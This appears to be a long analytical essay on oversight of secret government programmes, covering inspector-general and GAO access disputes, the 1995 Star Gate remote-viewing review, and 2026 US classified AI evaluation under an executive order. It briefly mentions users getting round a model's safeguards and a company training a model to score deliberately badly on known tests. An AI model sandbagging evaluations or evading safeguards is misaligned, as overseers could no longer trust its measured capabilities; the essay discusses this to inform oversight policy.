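Fox told the committee that agencies nevertheless used "delay, deny, deter" tactics against his office. Agencies control their own computers, staff and files, so his investigators usually have to ask for what they need. In January 2026 he received a complaint about how an agency had investigated the people who first handled the leaked memorandum. The law gave him 14 days to decide whether the complaint was urgent and credible. When one of his investigators asked the agency's inspector general about any related reviews, the office replied that it knew of no "responsive documents", although it had started a review of the same matter eight days earlier. When the deadline arrived, Fox was not confident that his staff had the evidence they needed.

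Fox was asking Congress for more power, so he had a reason to choose bad cases. Several of his other examples concern long waits for the Justice Department or the FBI, which technical auditors would not normally face. But he gives specific dates, and his account shows that a legal right of access can fail in practice even for an official inside the government. He also asked for explicit power to inspect every system "without exceptions for novel technologies". Without that power, an agency might argue that an AI model falls outside the records its inspector general may examine.

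An inspector general's independence depends on who appoints and dismisses them. In January 2025 the Trump administration fired several inspectors general, and the chair of their council said the council did not believe the dismissals were lawful, as Legis1 reports. Fox's official ODNI biography lists his previous job as senior adviser to the director of national intelligence, whose office he now oversees. Mark Greenblatt, a former inspector general, criticised the appointment for this reason (Greenblatt, in *Statement on National Security Agency Whistleblower Matter*). Fox's blunt testimony suggests he was willing to criticise intelligence officials, but it does not remove the conflict of interest.

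The committees have the widest legal reach but very few people to use it. Under the Department of Defense instruction, each defence and intelligence committee may have one professional staff member from each party with access to all the special access programmes in its jurisdiction, except waived ones. Members' personal staff get no access. For waived programmes, only the committees' staff directors receive the documents that justify the budget.

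Even a determined committee may learn the facts late. Fox recalled the Senate intelligence committee's study of the CIA's harsh interrogations, in which the committee's staff found that officials it oversaw had misrepresented some of the techniques to policymakers and Congress. The committee eventually corrected the record from inside the government.

### The dispute over GAO's role

Kel McClanahan, a lawyer who runs the non-profit firm National Security Counselors, has argued that this system wastes the government's best auditors. In his *Testimony Before the U.S. Senate Legislative Branch Appropriations Subcommittee* (2023), he noted that GAO has more employees with high-level intelligence clearances than the two intelligence committees have staff. He thinks the 2011 directive lets GAO investigate only matters that the committees cannot, "which amounts to basically nothing".

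GAO regularly reviews how the intelligence agencies vet their staff, manage their buildings and run shared services. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges ODNI Action on Personnel Vetting, Intelligence Challenges* (2026) reports that GAO found more than 60 per cent of selected data ODNI used to oversee security clearances in fiscal 2024 was not reliable enough. But ODNI had implemented only one of the 14 recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities in May 2025.

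McClanahan is more persuasive about the CIA's regulation. If an intelligence committee asks GAO to examine a restricted subject, the CIA sends the restricted information directly to the committee and omits it from its answer to GAO. The agency can fairly say that Congress still gets the facts, but the committee presumably went to GAO because it wanted trained auditors to analyse them. This procedure leaves that work to the committee's own small staff.

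The agencies' legal argument comes largely from a 1988 Justice Department opinion. GAO had wanted to examine whether American policymakers gave enough weight to crimes by senior foreign officials. The department's lawyers replied that GAO may evaluate programmes carried out under existing law, but not how the president conducts foreign policy under the Constitution. They added that when Congress created a system of reporting to the intelligence committees, it made that system its only way to obtain confidential intelligence.

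Dodaro rejected the claim of exclusivity in a 2010 letter, writing that neither the wording of the law nor its history supported it. GAO seems to have the stronger argument on management. The point about foreign policy would not rule out an audit of whether an agency had tested an AI model properly or overpaid for chips. A law that requires agencies to inform two committees also does not obviously forbid them to inform anyone else. But GAO cannot easily get a court to decide the question, because a statute bars it from suing over records of designated intelligence activities.

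In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, argues that classification already hides national security decisions from most of the people who might check them. When officials rely on AI, they may not understand how it reached its recommendation. Even with better access, an overseer would then struggle to establish whether a decision was lawful, whether the advice behind it was good, and who was to blame for a mistake. In a lecture summarised by Carnegie Mellon University, she also described oversight by Congress and the courts as reactive.

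Deeks wants to keep inside oversight. She proposes that Congress regulate high-risk national security AI with a law modelled on the one for covert action, or at least require regular reports on its use. Congress could also create a joint committee on AI with permanent expert staff. She would add checks by allied governments, American states and technology companies, which already know some of the secrets or supply the tools.

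Her argument points to a limit in how committees usually work. Legislators question officials and read their documents, which works when the officials can explain what they did. If nobody can fully explain a model's behaviour, overseers also need people who can test it. Few committees have such staff, and a security clearance does not teach someone how to test a model.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

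The main recent bills would give more power to inspectors general, not to GAO. In July 2025 the Senate Intelligence Committee (2025) added a section to its annual bill that would have inspectors general review reforms of special access programmes and their intelligence equivalents. On 9 June 2026 committee chairmen Rick Crawford and Chuck Grassley introduced a bill to give Fox's office the law enforcement powers that other major inspectors general have.

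The House intelligence committee included those powers in its annual bill for fiscal 2027. The bill would also "significantly" increase funding for the agencies' use of frontier AI models, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), though the unclassified text gives no amount. The committee complained that a significant part of the intelligence budget did not appear in the documents it received, and noted that only one intelligence agency had ever passed a financial audit without reservations, although all have had to produce audited accounts since 2014. The bill would forbid agencies to conceal financial information from the intelligence committees, ExecutiveGov reports. If the best-informed members of Congress cannot trace all the spending, they are unlikely to know in detail how a secret AI project uses its share.

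Another proposal would make inspectors general less independent of the president, whose agencies they investigate. In September 2026 the House Oversight Committee advanced a bill to abolish the council of inspectors general and give the White House authority to oversee them, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

GAO has had trouble getting even unclassified records. For 18 months it tried to find out what the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting initiative that President Trump created in January 2025, had been able to see in six civilian agencies' computer systems. GAO's *DOGE* (2026) reports that two agencies did not answer its requests for information about that access and the other four gave only partial answers, so GAO could not determine how far the access went. FedScoop's *Agencies largely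 stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE’s data practices* (2026) reports that one agency's lawyer told GAO it lacked authority to do an audit at the request of a committee's senior opposition member. GAO insisted it had ample authority, but it still had to publish without the evidence. An agency running a classified programme could raise the same objection and also cite secrecy.

The Pentagon has also withheld some completed work by auditors and testers from the public. In July 2026 it blocked publication of GAO's yearly report on the F-35 fighter for the first time in more than 20 years (South China Morning Post's *Pentagon blocks review of F-35 project for first time* (2026)). It labelled the report Controlled Unclassified Information, a category for material that is restricted but not classified. Only members of four defence committees received an edited version, according to Kommersant's *Пентагон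 впервые за 20 лет запретил публиковать отчет по истребителям F-35*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Legislators could still question the programme's managers, but outsiders could not check whether they did.

By August the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office had removed its public reports from its website, including some that had been available for years. An official said adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a serious argument for limiting who can read them, because AI makes it easier to combine harmless-looking facts into something revealing. The argument is weaker for old reports that adversaries have probably already copied.

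The department had already cut the testing office's staff by about 74 per cent and its budget by nearly 80 per cent, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). If the public can no longer read the test reports, it has to rely on this smaller office and on Congress to find the faults.

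## Does the unclassified part represent the whole? The Star Gate review of 1995

The panel that reviewed Star Gate's research in 1995 worked almost entirely from unclassified records. The CIA later released many of its working papers on the review, including memos about which documents the panel could read. These papers help show how far the unclassified records represented the whole.

Star Gate was the last of several American programmes that tried to gather intelligence by "remote viewing", the supposed ability to describe distant places. The CIA ran the first such programme from 1972 to 1977, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was directly involved from about 1985. Besides using viewers against real targets, Star Gate paid for laboratory experiments and studied similar work abroad. The experiments took place at SRI International, formerly the Stanford Research Institute, until 1989,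 and later at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a defence contractor. Edwin May, who directed the research from 1986, recalls in his account of the work, *Star Gate*, that the whole effort cost more than $20 million.

### How the CIA chose its reviewers

Congress told the CIA to take over Star Gate from the DIA, review its past results and find out which of its records could be declassified. The CIA therefore had to decide whether the programme was worth keeping. The CIA's *Status Of STARGATE Program* (1995) set out a plan for the National Research Council, the research arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to assemble a panel of experts and report by the summer.

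The council refused. John Swets, who chaired its commission on behavioural sciences, thought his 1988 study for the Army had already settled the question, according to *Star Gate Review Contract* (1995), a CIA memo of 2 May. That study had found little or no support for the usefulness of remote viewing. But Mumford, Rose and Goslin (1995) pointed out in *An Evaluation of Remote Viewing* that it had covered only the unclassified research up to 1986, and researchers had since done perhaps 50 to 100 more studies.

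The memo recommended the American Institutes for Research (AIR) instead. AIR had offered to finish the review in half the time and for less money, and to hire anyone the council had already approached. Its president, David Goslin, had been a senior official at the council and had overseen the 1988 study. The CIA official expected the new review to be "substantively equivalent" to the one the council would have done.

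AIR chose two outside experts to represent the two sides of the dispute. Jessica Utts, a statistician at the University of California, Davis, thought the evidence for psychic abilities was good. Ray Hyman, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, was a well-known sceptic who had served on the committee behind the 1988 study. Utts had helped write a rebuttal, *Reply to the National Research Council Study on Parapsychology*, which complained that Hyman had publicly taken a negative position before the committee began its work. She had also been a visiting scientist at SRI and had co-written a 1989 survey of SRI's research that the panel now had to assess. AIR's own scientists, Michael Mumford and Andrew Rose, had no background in the field and were to weigh any disagreement that the experts could not resolve.

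### What the panel could read

In April 1995 someone working on the review sorted the contractors' reports at the Star Gate office into classified and unclassified lists. The CIA's *Status of Contractor Reports and Annotated Bibliographies* (1995) records that one copy of each unclassified report went to the CIA, while the classified ones stayed in secure containers at the office. The office had no copy of the original for some of the sanitised reports, so nobody there could check what had been left out.

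The CIA also hired May to assist the reviewers without doing any new research, according to its *Tasking of Edwin C. May of SAIC to facilitate government program review* (1995). On 26 May the CIA (1995) sent him a marked-up list of SRI reports and asked which of those missing from the Star Gate office mattered to the review. In the letter, it reminded him that the outside panel "can review only unclassified documents". It also marked some reports that he and a colleague might already have destroyed while going through his files.

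The CIA list of 1 June listed 88 reports for the panel, not counting published literature or nine more reports that might follow. The contractors had written 41 of the 88 without secret material. Of these, 32 came from SAIC and only 9 from SRI, although SRI had run the research for much longer. Another 35, or 40 per cent of the total, were sanitised versions of secret SRI reports, and the remaining 12 came from May's files. The panel reviewed about 80 publications. Mumford, acting as a cleared reviewer, also read one document that remained classified and gave his colleagues an unclassified summary.

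AIR's report could easily give readers the impression that almost nothing else was still secret. It says that the CIA had transferred "all reports and documents relevant to the review" and mentions only the one classified exception. But on 19 September, ten days before AIR finished, a contractor told the CIA about a plan to review 43 boxes of material on Star Gate and its predecessors for declassification (CIA, 1995). Perhaps AIR meant only that a single relevant research report was still secret, but its readers could not judge that because they did not know about the boxes.

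### Why the boxes do not give a percentage

Comparing the panel's 88 reports with the 43 boxes cannot show what share of the record the panel saw, because a box does not hold a fixed number of reports. One box might hold a few thick studies and another hundreds of invoices and letters. The boxes may also have contained copies of reports the panel already had and papers that had never been secret.

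Counting reports would not solve the problem either, because many of the panel's 80 publications summarised several experiments, while others were progress reports that a later report replaced. The 1989 survey of SRI's work covered fifteen years in one document. If officials had released that survey but withheld all the original reports, the panel would have seen a tiny fraction of the pages but a good part of the results. It would still have lacked the detail it needed to check them.

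Records published later give some idea of the scale. Broderick (2020), in *The Star Gate Archives*, reviewed four volumes of programme records that May and Sonali Bhatt Marwaha published in 2018 and 2019. The volumes total 2,342 pages, including 715 in the volume on operations. These are page counts, though, and the question is about tests.

A percentage is meaningful only if it counts one kind of unit, such as experiments or requests to the remote viewers, and there is a complete list of those units. The Office of Technology Assessment and the physicists who studied beam weapons could say how much of their text officials had withheld because each was describing one finished report. Star Gate's records, by contrast, had accumulated over two decades at several agencies and two contractors.

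### What the reviewers of operations saw

In July and August 1995, one of AIR's scientists investigated whether remote viewing had been useful to intelligence officers by interviewing the programme manager, the three remaining viewers and seven representatives of the agencies that had used the service. A retired intelligence officer took notes, and a CIA representative attended when necessary to explain the review and deal with security concerns. AIR interviewed only people involved when the programme stopped work that spring, because it expected memories of the 1970s to be unreliable and hard to verify.

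The reviewers also had numerical scores from the programme's users. Star Gate had received more than 200 requests from military organisations since 1986, but nobody had asked the users to score the answers until 1994. By May 1995, five organisations had scored the answers to 40 requests. An analyst, whom the report does not name, had read the file on each of these requests, including the viewers' answers and the users' comments.

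The users gave each viewer's answer one score for accuracy, from 1 ("true") to 6 ("unsure"), and another for value, from 1 ("major significance") to 5 ("no value"). The average accuracy score was 3.0, which meant "possibly true". The average value score was 3.5, about halfway between "of value" and "low value". Thirteen of the 99 accuracy scores were 1s, but none of the 100 value scores were.

The analyst doubted most of the top accuracy scores. In one test, a viewer described a crowded site with lots of animals, where casually dressed, serious-looking people walked down a narrow ramp. The site was a prison. The evaluator gave the answer a 1, noting that prisoners dress casually and that one of them had been feeding a cat. In that series, the evaluator was also the person who had visited the site the viewer was meant to describe, and so could find a match in a vague answer. All the evaluators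 in the series agreed that someone who did not know the site would have given lower scores.

Belief also seems to have affected the scores. Two organisations asked about similar targets. The average accuracy score was 4.1 at one, where most of the evaluators were sceptical, and 2.9 at the other, where a manager who believed in remote viewing made the final decision on every score. The viewers told AIR that they sometimes changed their reports to fit what they already knew about a target, and that earlier managers had edited reports as well.

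The users said they had tried the service because it was free and their problems were very hard. One group investigating a suspected spy made four requests, giving the viewers more information each time. The viewers never mentioned the large transfers of money that the investigators already knew about. According to Mumford and colleagues, no agency had ever used a viewing to guide an intelligence operation.

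The 40 scored requests were at most a fifth of the total, and all came from the programme's last phase. They were still a better sample than a collection of striking cases, because the programme had asked users to rate every request in 1994 and nobody chose the requests for their results. Some users may not have replied.

Eight earlier requests, from 1993, asked the viewers to find tunnels on a map of North Korea and had received only a written evaluation. The analyst called much of the evaluation complimentary but said that it was full of hedges and gave no real detail about whether the answers had been useful. AIR's report included a sanitised extract so that readers could judge. The copy that the CIA later released omits that page because officials exempted it from disclosure, so the public can read the analyst's criticism of one of the more favourable evaluations but not the evaluation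 itself.

### Same experiments, opposite conclusions

In a typical recent experiment, a viewer tried to describe a photograph from *National Geographic* that the experimenters had picked at random. A judge who did not know which one had been picked then compared the description with five photographs, including the right one, and ranked them from best match to worst. By chance, the right photograph would have an average rank of 3.

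The researchers measured how far a series of trials departed from chance by subtracting the average rank from 3 and dividing by the square root of 2, the standard deviation of the ranks 1 to 5. An average rank of 2.72 gives an effect size of 0.2, which social scientists call small, and 2.29 gives 0.5, which they call medium.

In *An Assessment of the Evidence for Psychic Functioning*, Utts (1996) concluded that psychic ability was "well established" by the standards applied to any other science. She argued that the results were far beyond chance and that other laboratories had found effects of similar size. She saw little point in further experiments designed only to prove that the ability existed.

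Hyman (1995), in *Evaluation of Program on Anomalous Mental Phenomena*, agreed that chance could not explain the results and that the recent experiments avoided the obvious flaws of the early ones. But he pointed out that a subtle mistake in the method, rather than a psychic ability, could produce such results, and he did not think the researchers had ruled such mistakes out.

AIR largely agreed with Hyman on this point. It accepted that the experiments showed a statistically significant effect, but noted that they used the same viewers, the same pictures and only one judge, apparently May himself. Without a second judge, nobody could tell whether the effect came from the viewers' descriptions or from May's skill at interpreting them. AIR also concluded that remote viewing had no demonstrated value for intelligence work and that the government should stop using it.

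Utts and Hyman worked from the same file, so unequal access did not cause their disagreement about the experiments. More reports from the same laboratory, with the same judge, would probably not have settled it.

Hyman concentrated on ten experiments at SAIC because they were the most recent, he had little time, and he considered them the only ones with adequate documentation. He partly blamed secrecy for the lack of well-documented experiments. For most of the programme's life, other scientists could not referee its reports or repeat its promising experiments in their own laboratories. Declassifying all the records would not have provided this outside scrutiny, because the repeat experiments had never taken place.

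### May's objection

May rejected the review's conclusions. He accused the CIA of reaching its verdict on intelligence use before the evaluation began. In his view, the agency had limited the data to exclude positive findings, deliberately avoided interviewing important early participants and ignored earlier Defense Department reviews.

Parts of this are true. AIR interviewed nobody from the 1970s, and more than 150 of the requests since 1986 had no scores. The programme also had its own committee of scientists with security clearances. Under an Army contract that began in 1986, they approved the design of each experiment and wrote a critique of every final report. The committee had 12 members at first and five after a budget cut. May says that the Army wanted sceptics and that their criticism greatly improved the work, though his contract paid them. These scientists had seen secret work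 that the 1995 panel could not read, so their critiques would have been an obvious source for AIR.

The CIA's close involvement is a further reason for some suspicion. The contractor who wrote about the 43 boxes also reported helping to write and edit the American Institutes for Research report. Between the draft of 22 September and the final version a week later, somebody added the words "if, indeed, it exists at all" to a sentence about the nature of remote viewing. But the draft already contained the main conclusions, and neither version shows that the CIA dictated them.

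The evidence that anyone deliberately removed successes from the research file is weak. AIR asked May to name every separate study since the 1988 review and to list those he thought gave the strongest evidence, which the panel then gave special attention. A month earlier, the CIA had asked him which missing reports mattered and told him to send them by 15 July, including the classified ones. If he knew of a secret experiment with impressive results, he had a strong motive and several opportunities to say so. The timetable was a more realistic obstacle, because a classified report that arrived in mid-July still had to be declassified, and Utts finished her review on 1 September.

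The panel also included positive findings. It reported that viewers scored above chance, and it printed in full Utts's argument that they had psychic powers. Her review discusses two of the programme's most celebrated successes. In one, a viewer who supposedly knew only that the target was a technical site in the United States drew a microwave generator, and May later judged the description 80 per cent accurate. In the other, from 1973, a viewer allegedly named code words used at a secret American facility.

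Paul H. Smith made a separate criticism in *Addendum & Corrections*, part of a long commentary on the review. He thought the research AIR evaluated was of limited value for showing that remote viewing was real or for improving its use in the field. His criticism concerns the kind of research AIR examined and does not support the charge that somebody hid the successes.

May's own examples also have a selection problem. He describes the search for James Dozier, an American general kidnapped in Italy in 1981. One viewer's responses included a drawing of a circular park with a cathedral, which searchers matched to Padua, where the general was later rescued. To judge this match, a reader would need to know how many other drawings the viewers had made and how many of those matched other places or none. AIR also suspected that in some of the well-known cases the viewers had known more about the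 target than the published accounts implied.

### How selection can turn a success into a failure

May's charge could still be true of another programme. A simple example, using invented numbers that do not describe Star Gate, shows how much this kind of selection could distort a review's findings.

Suppose a secret programme runs 100 tests. Guesswork would produce about 10 successes, but 40 of the tests succeed, so the programme has found something real. Officials then release 10 per cent of the successes and 70 per cent of the failures, perhaps because each success reveals an ability they want to hide. Reviewers receive four successes and 42 failures, a success rate of 8.7 per cent, and reasonably conclude that the programme does no better than guessing.

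They could correct this if they knew the release rates. The calculation is easiest with odds, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures. The successes that reviewers see are the true number multiplied by the successes' release rate, and the same goes for failures. Dividing one by the other and rearranging gives:

**true odds = observed odds × (failures' release rate ÷ successes' release rate)**

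Here the observed odds of success are 4/42. Failures are released at seven times the rate of successes, so the true odds are 4/42 × 7, or 2/3. Two successes for every three failures gives the correct success rate of 40 per cent.

Reviewers do not need both release rates, because only the ratio between them matters. The same 46 records fit very different programmes:

| Failures' release rate ÷ successes' release rate | True success rate |
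|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 8.7% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 4 | 28% |
| 7 | 40% |

So even a rough estimate of the ratio can be useful. If the ratio is above about 2.6, at least 20 of the 100 tests succeeded, and guessing would do that well only about once in 500 such series.

Selection can also make a programme look better than it is, for example when officials hide failed weapons tests that reveal a weakness. Reviewers who know only that some tests are missing cannot tell whether their estimate is too high or too low.

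More documents do not help if officials choose them in the same way. If the reviewers had at first received half as many records, with two successes and 21 failures, the success rate would also have been 8.7 per cent. The second half would have left that estimate unchanged and made the reviewers more confident in a wrong answer.

An index of the withheld records would help much more. If it gave only the number of missing tests, 54, the reviewers would know that the true success rate was between 4 and 58 per cent. That range is wide, but knowing it would stop them from reporting 8.7 per cent as a finding. If the index also gave each test's outcome, it would show 36 missing successes and 18 missing failures, and the reviewers could calculate the true success rate without reading the withheld records.

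Officials might object that anyone with such an index could work out how well the programme performs, which is secret. They could instead let one cleared person pick ten of the missing tests at random and tell the reviewers whether those tests succeeded about as often as the ones in the released records. In this example about two-thirds of the missing tests succeeded, so the person would typically find six or seven successes among the ten. If the missing tests were like the released ones, there would usually be one success or none.

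The formula assumes that officials release a typical selection of the successes and a typical selection of the failures. If they release only the least impressive successes, reviewers may get the success rate right and still underestimate what the programme can do. With only four successes in view, one more or one fewer would also change the estimate considerably. If officials release no successes, the formula requires division by zero, and reviewers need an index or a look at the secret records.

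It also assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as a success. This was a serious problem for Star Gate, where an evaluator could count a cat as a match for "lots of animals". The classified and unclassified lists from April 1995 partially indexed the contractors' reports, but no list could have shown the outcomes of most of the requests to the viewers, because nobody had scored them before 1994.

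AIR's analyst suggested a way to recover some of those outcomes. Between late 1990 and January 1991 the programme had asked viewers about coming events in the Middle East, and later it asked about North Korea's intentions. By 1995 a reviewer could have compared all of those predictions with what happened, though some comparisons might have required classified information. The analyst left this for a later study, if any sponsor was interested.

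## What is public about classified AI work in the United States in 2026

Anyone assessing classified AI work from outside in 2026 has an executive order, a few official statements and press reports that rely mostly on unnamed officials. Star Gate's reviewers, by comparison, had 88 unclassified reports. The 2026 sources cover several activities that are easy to confuse. An agency may run a company's finished model on a classified network so that staff can use it on classified documents. It may train a model on classified data, which changes the model's weights. Or it may run classified tests on a model that a company has built and plans to release.

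### Using commercial models on classified networks

Officials have confirmed on the record that the military uses commercial models on classified systems. In September, the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of this work had moved from Anthropic's models to other companies' (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic had wanted contract terms restricting the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes" and designated the company a supply chain risk, a designation Anthropic is contesting in court.

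The intelligence agencies have been less open. In May, the *New York Times*, citing current and former officials, reported that the White House had approved a secret $9 billion request for AI chips, which Congress still had to approve. According to the Philadelphia Inquirer's reprint of the story, *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, the agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from ordinary ones. They had too few of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips to test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT. The NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos model with the White House's permission, despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company. The White House declined to discuss the shortage and complained of "selectively sourced, unverified claims".

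The public therefore knows that secret work depends on these models, but knows very little about how well they perform. For example, the Pentagon has not explained precisely how it used AI to find targets in Iran.

### Training models on classified data

Training a model on a secret report can store the report in the model's weights, but using the model to read the report and answer a question does not. There is much less evidence that anyone in government has trained a large commercial model on secret reports than that anyone has used one to read them.

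In March 2026, *MIT Technology Review* reported, citing one unnamed defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train models on classified data. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, the department would put a copy of a company's model in a data centre accredited for secret work and train it there. The department would still own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. Officials first wanted to test how well the models worked with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

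Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* cites a warning from Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, that a model shared across the department might give people information above their clearance. Officials would therefore probably have to treat the trained model as classified, so an auditor without a clearance could not ask it questions.

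Later news reports do not show whether the plan went ahead. In September, Vincent described "military-tuned" models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for staff, but that platform is unclassified, and a company can tune a model for the military without classified data.

None of these accounts describes a frontier training run done wholly under classification. The March plan starts with a model already trained by a company. The chip shortage also makes such a run on the intelligence agencies' own cloud unlikely before this summer, because agencies that could not run the newest ChatGPT would have struggled to train its equal. The shortage is weak evidence about the rest of the government, which may have other computers. Officials may also keep even the existence of a special access programme secret.

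### Executive Order 14409

The third activity is the best documented publicly, because President Trump set it up in a published order on 2 June 2026. The models come from companies, and the secrecy mainly concerns how the government tests them.

The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks 60 days to design, among other things, a "classified benchmarking process". This is a set of secret tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", which would include finding and exploiting flaws in software. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The section does not cover other dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

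The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A company could ask the government whether a model it was developing was likely to qualify. If so, it could give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", organisations that get it early to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. The company and the government would choose the partners together. The public might wait considerably longer than 30 days, because the partners would also get access first.

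The order rules out using this section to create a compulsory licence, but the government had other powers. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department invoked export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Officials had reportedly learned that users could get round the models' safeguards (America First Policy Institute, *Under the Radar*). Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone, and the department lifted the last controls on 30 June. A company deciding whether to volunteer for review would have had this in mind.

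The institute, a think tank that supports the administration, also points out that the framework covers models that companies plan to release. Companies use their newest models internally first, and in early 2026 those were about two months ahead of the public ones. Officials with full access to the secret benchmark may therefore never have tested the most capable models. The institute suggests that companies report regularly to the government on their unreleased models, including test scores and the computing power they use. This would help officials, but the public would not necessarily learn anything from the reports.

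### A finished framework that nobody published

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework was complete. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds were classified but the framework was not, and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The official still refused to describe the framework, saying that unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That remark gives no security reason for withholding the text.

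A small civilian centre in the Commerce Department had also stopped issuing public reports on how AI models performed in its tests. The administration reportedly asked it to do so within days of the order, as Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and was still not publishing. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people thought this might bring the centre more influence and money, while others feared that officials would soften its findings.

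### The lawsuit and the sixty pages

Protect Democracy, a non-profit, requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act. On 1 September it sued four agencies, including the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) seeks the unclassified rules, the names of the participants and the criteria for deciding who gets access, but not the classified benchmarks or thresholds. The group asked the court to speed up the request because companies release new models every few weeks, and each release may go through the review before anyone outside knows how the review works.

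In mid-September the government released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out, Marcus (2026) reports in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. He could learn little more than that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Ethan Klein, the chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four subjects: the framework's text, the names of the trusted partners, the legal authority for the review, and the terms on which companies join GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that the White House set up under the same order. On 30 October the National Cyber Director's office replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages. It withheld every page and said that no part could reasonably be separated and released.

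The reply came with an index describing each withheld record. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it.

| Withheld record | Date | Pages | Grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberations |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 24 May | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberations |
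| 28 messages to AI companies naming trusted partners | 25 June to 17 September | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The first listed message about trusted partners is dated five weeks before the framework, so officials were clearing organisations for early access before they had finished writing the rules. On legal authority, the government pointed only to the draft order, which is older than both the signed order and the framework. The index includes no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. Such a document may not exist, or the agencies may not have found it.

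The index does not show what the framework requires, which companies take part or which models it covers. The 28 messages could be about many models, or about several rounds of changes to the partners for a single model.

The national security exemption is the government's strongest-sounding ground and the most puzzling. It applies only to properly classified information, yet in August an official had reportedly called the framework unclassified. The official may have been wrong, or may have meant that only part of it was unclassified. Somebody may also have classified it later. Obama's order allows officials to classify a record after a member of the public has requested it, but only document by document and with a senior official's involvement. According to the letter, disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". That phrase matches neither the order's wording for Secret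 nor its wording for Top Secret, so it does not settle the framework's classification.

The reasons for withholding the partners' names are easier to understand. The government says it derived the names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted for national security purposes. The names might also help a hacker who wanted to steal an unreleased model, since each partner has access to one. Neither reason explains why the criteria for choosing partners, if any exist, must be secret.

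By 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these claims. A judge in such a case may read the withheld records in private and decide whether the exemptions apply. That would give the public an independent opinion on the secrecy, but not on the quality of the government's tests.

### What critics want the government to publish

Few of the critics object to secret tests as such. Hickok, who runs a research centre on AI policy, accepts that publishing the benchmark could show adversaries which attacks the government can and cannot detect. A company could also train its model to do well, or deliberately badly, on questions it had seen. These are good reasons to hide the test questions, but they do not obviously justify hiding the rules of the process or the number of models reviewed.

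In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) proposes a public threshold alongside the secret tests. She draws on export controls, which for decades have set published limits, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. With a public threshold, a developer could predict before a training run finished whether the government would want to review the model.

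The comparison is limited because an engineer can read the length of a key from the design, but nobody knows how good an AI model is at hacking until somebody tests it. A threshold that developers can check in advance must therefore use something simpler, such as the amount of computation used in training. An earlier American rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵. De Mooy warns that computation is only a screen. Better methods produce more capable models with the same number of operations, and later training can change what a model does with little extra computation. She would combine the public threshold with tests for dangerous abilities and let officials revise the number.

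She also wants annual unclassified statistics on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided, with summary reports to Congress. If officials restricted a model, they would have to announce it promptly and give a reason. A company could appeal, and if a review ran past its deadline, the company could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power. Most of these measures would disclose little beyond what outsiders can already guess from delayed releases. Announcing a restriction might tell foreign spies which model was worth stealing, but the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June was already obvious to every customer.

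Statistics could show that reviews were slow or that officials approved everything, but not whether the benchmark measures hacking ability well. Somebody has to examine the tests to determine that. Hickok complains that the order gives GAO no role and requires no unclassified summary for Congress. GAO keeps its general right to agency records even though the order doesn't mention it, but the NSA could try to refuse access by describing the benchmark as core intelligence work.

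In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu suggests different examiners, namely federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. She objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch errors. Under her proposal, government officials would still make the final decision, and the national standards institute would publish the criteria for trusted partners.

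These centres have the advantage of not depending on money from AI companies, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They would be well placed to find a technical mistake in the benchmark, but less well placed to criticise the agency in public. Liu's proposal would be more convincing if the centres also had the right to publish an unclassified summary that the NSA could not rewrite.

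### What outsiders could infer from a building

People outside government can look for signs of a frontier training run without waiting for documents. Such a run needs a large building full of chips, and the building's electricity and cooling are hard to hide. The following example is hypothetical and uses round numbers.

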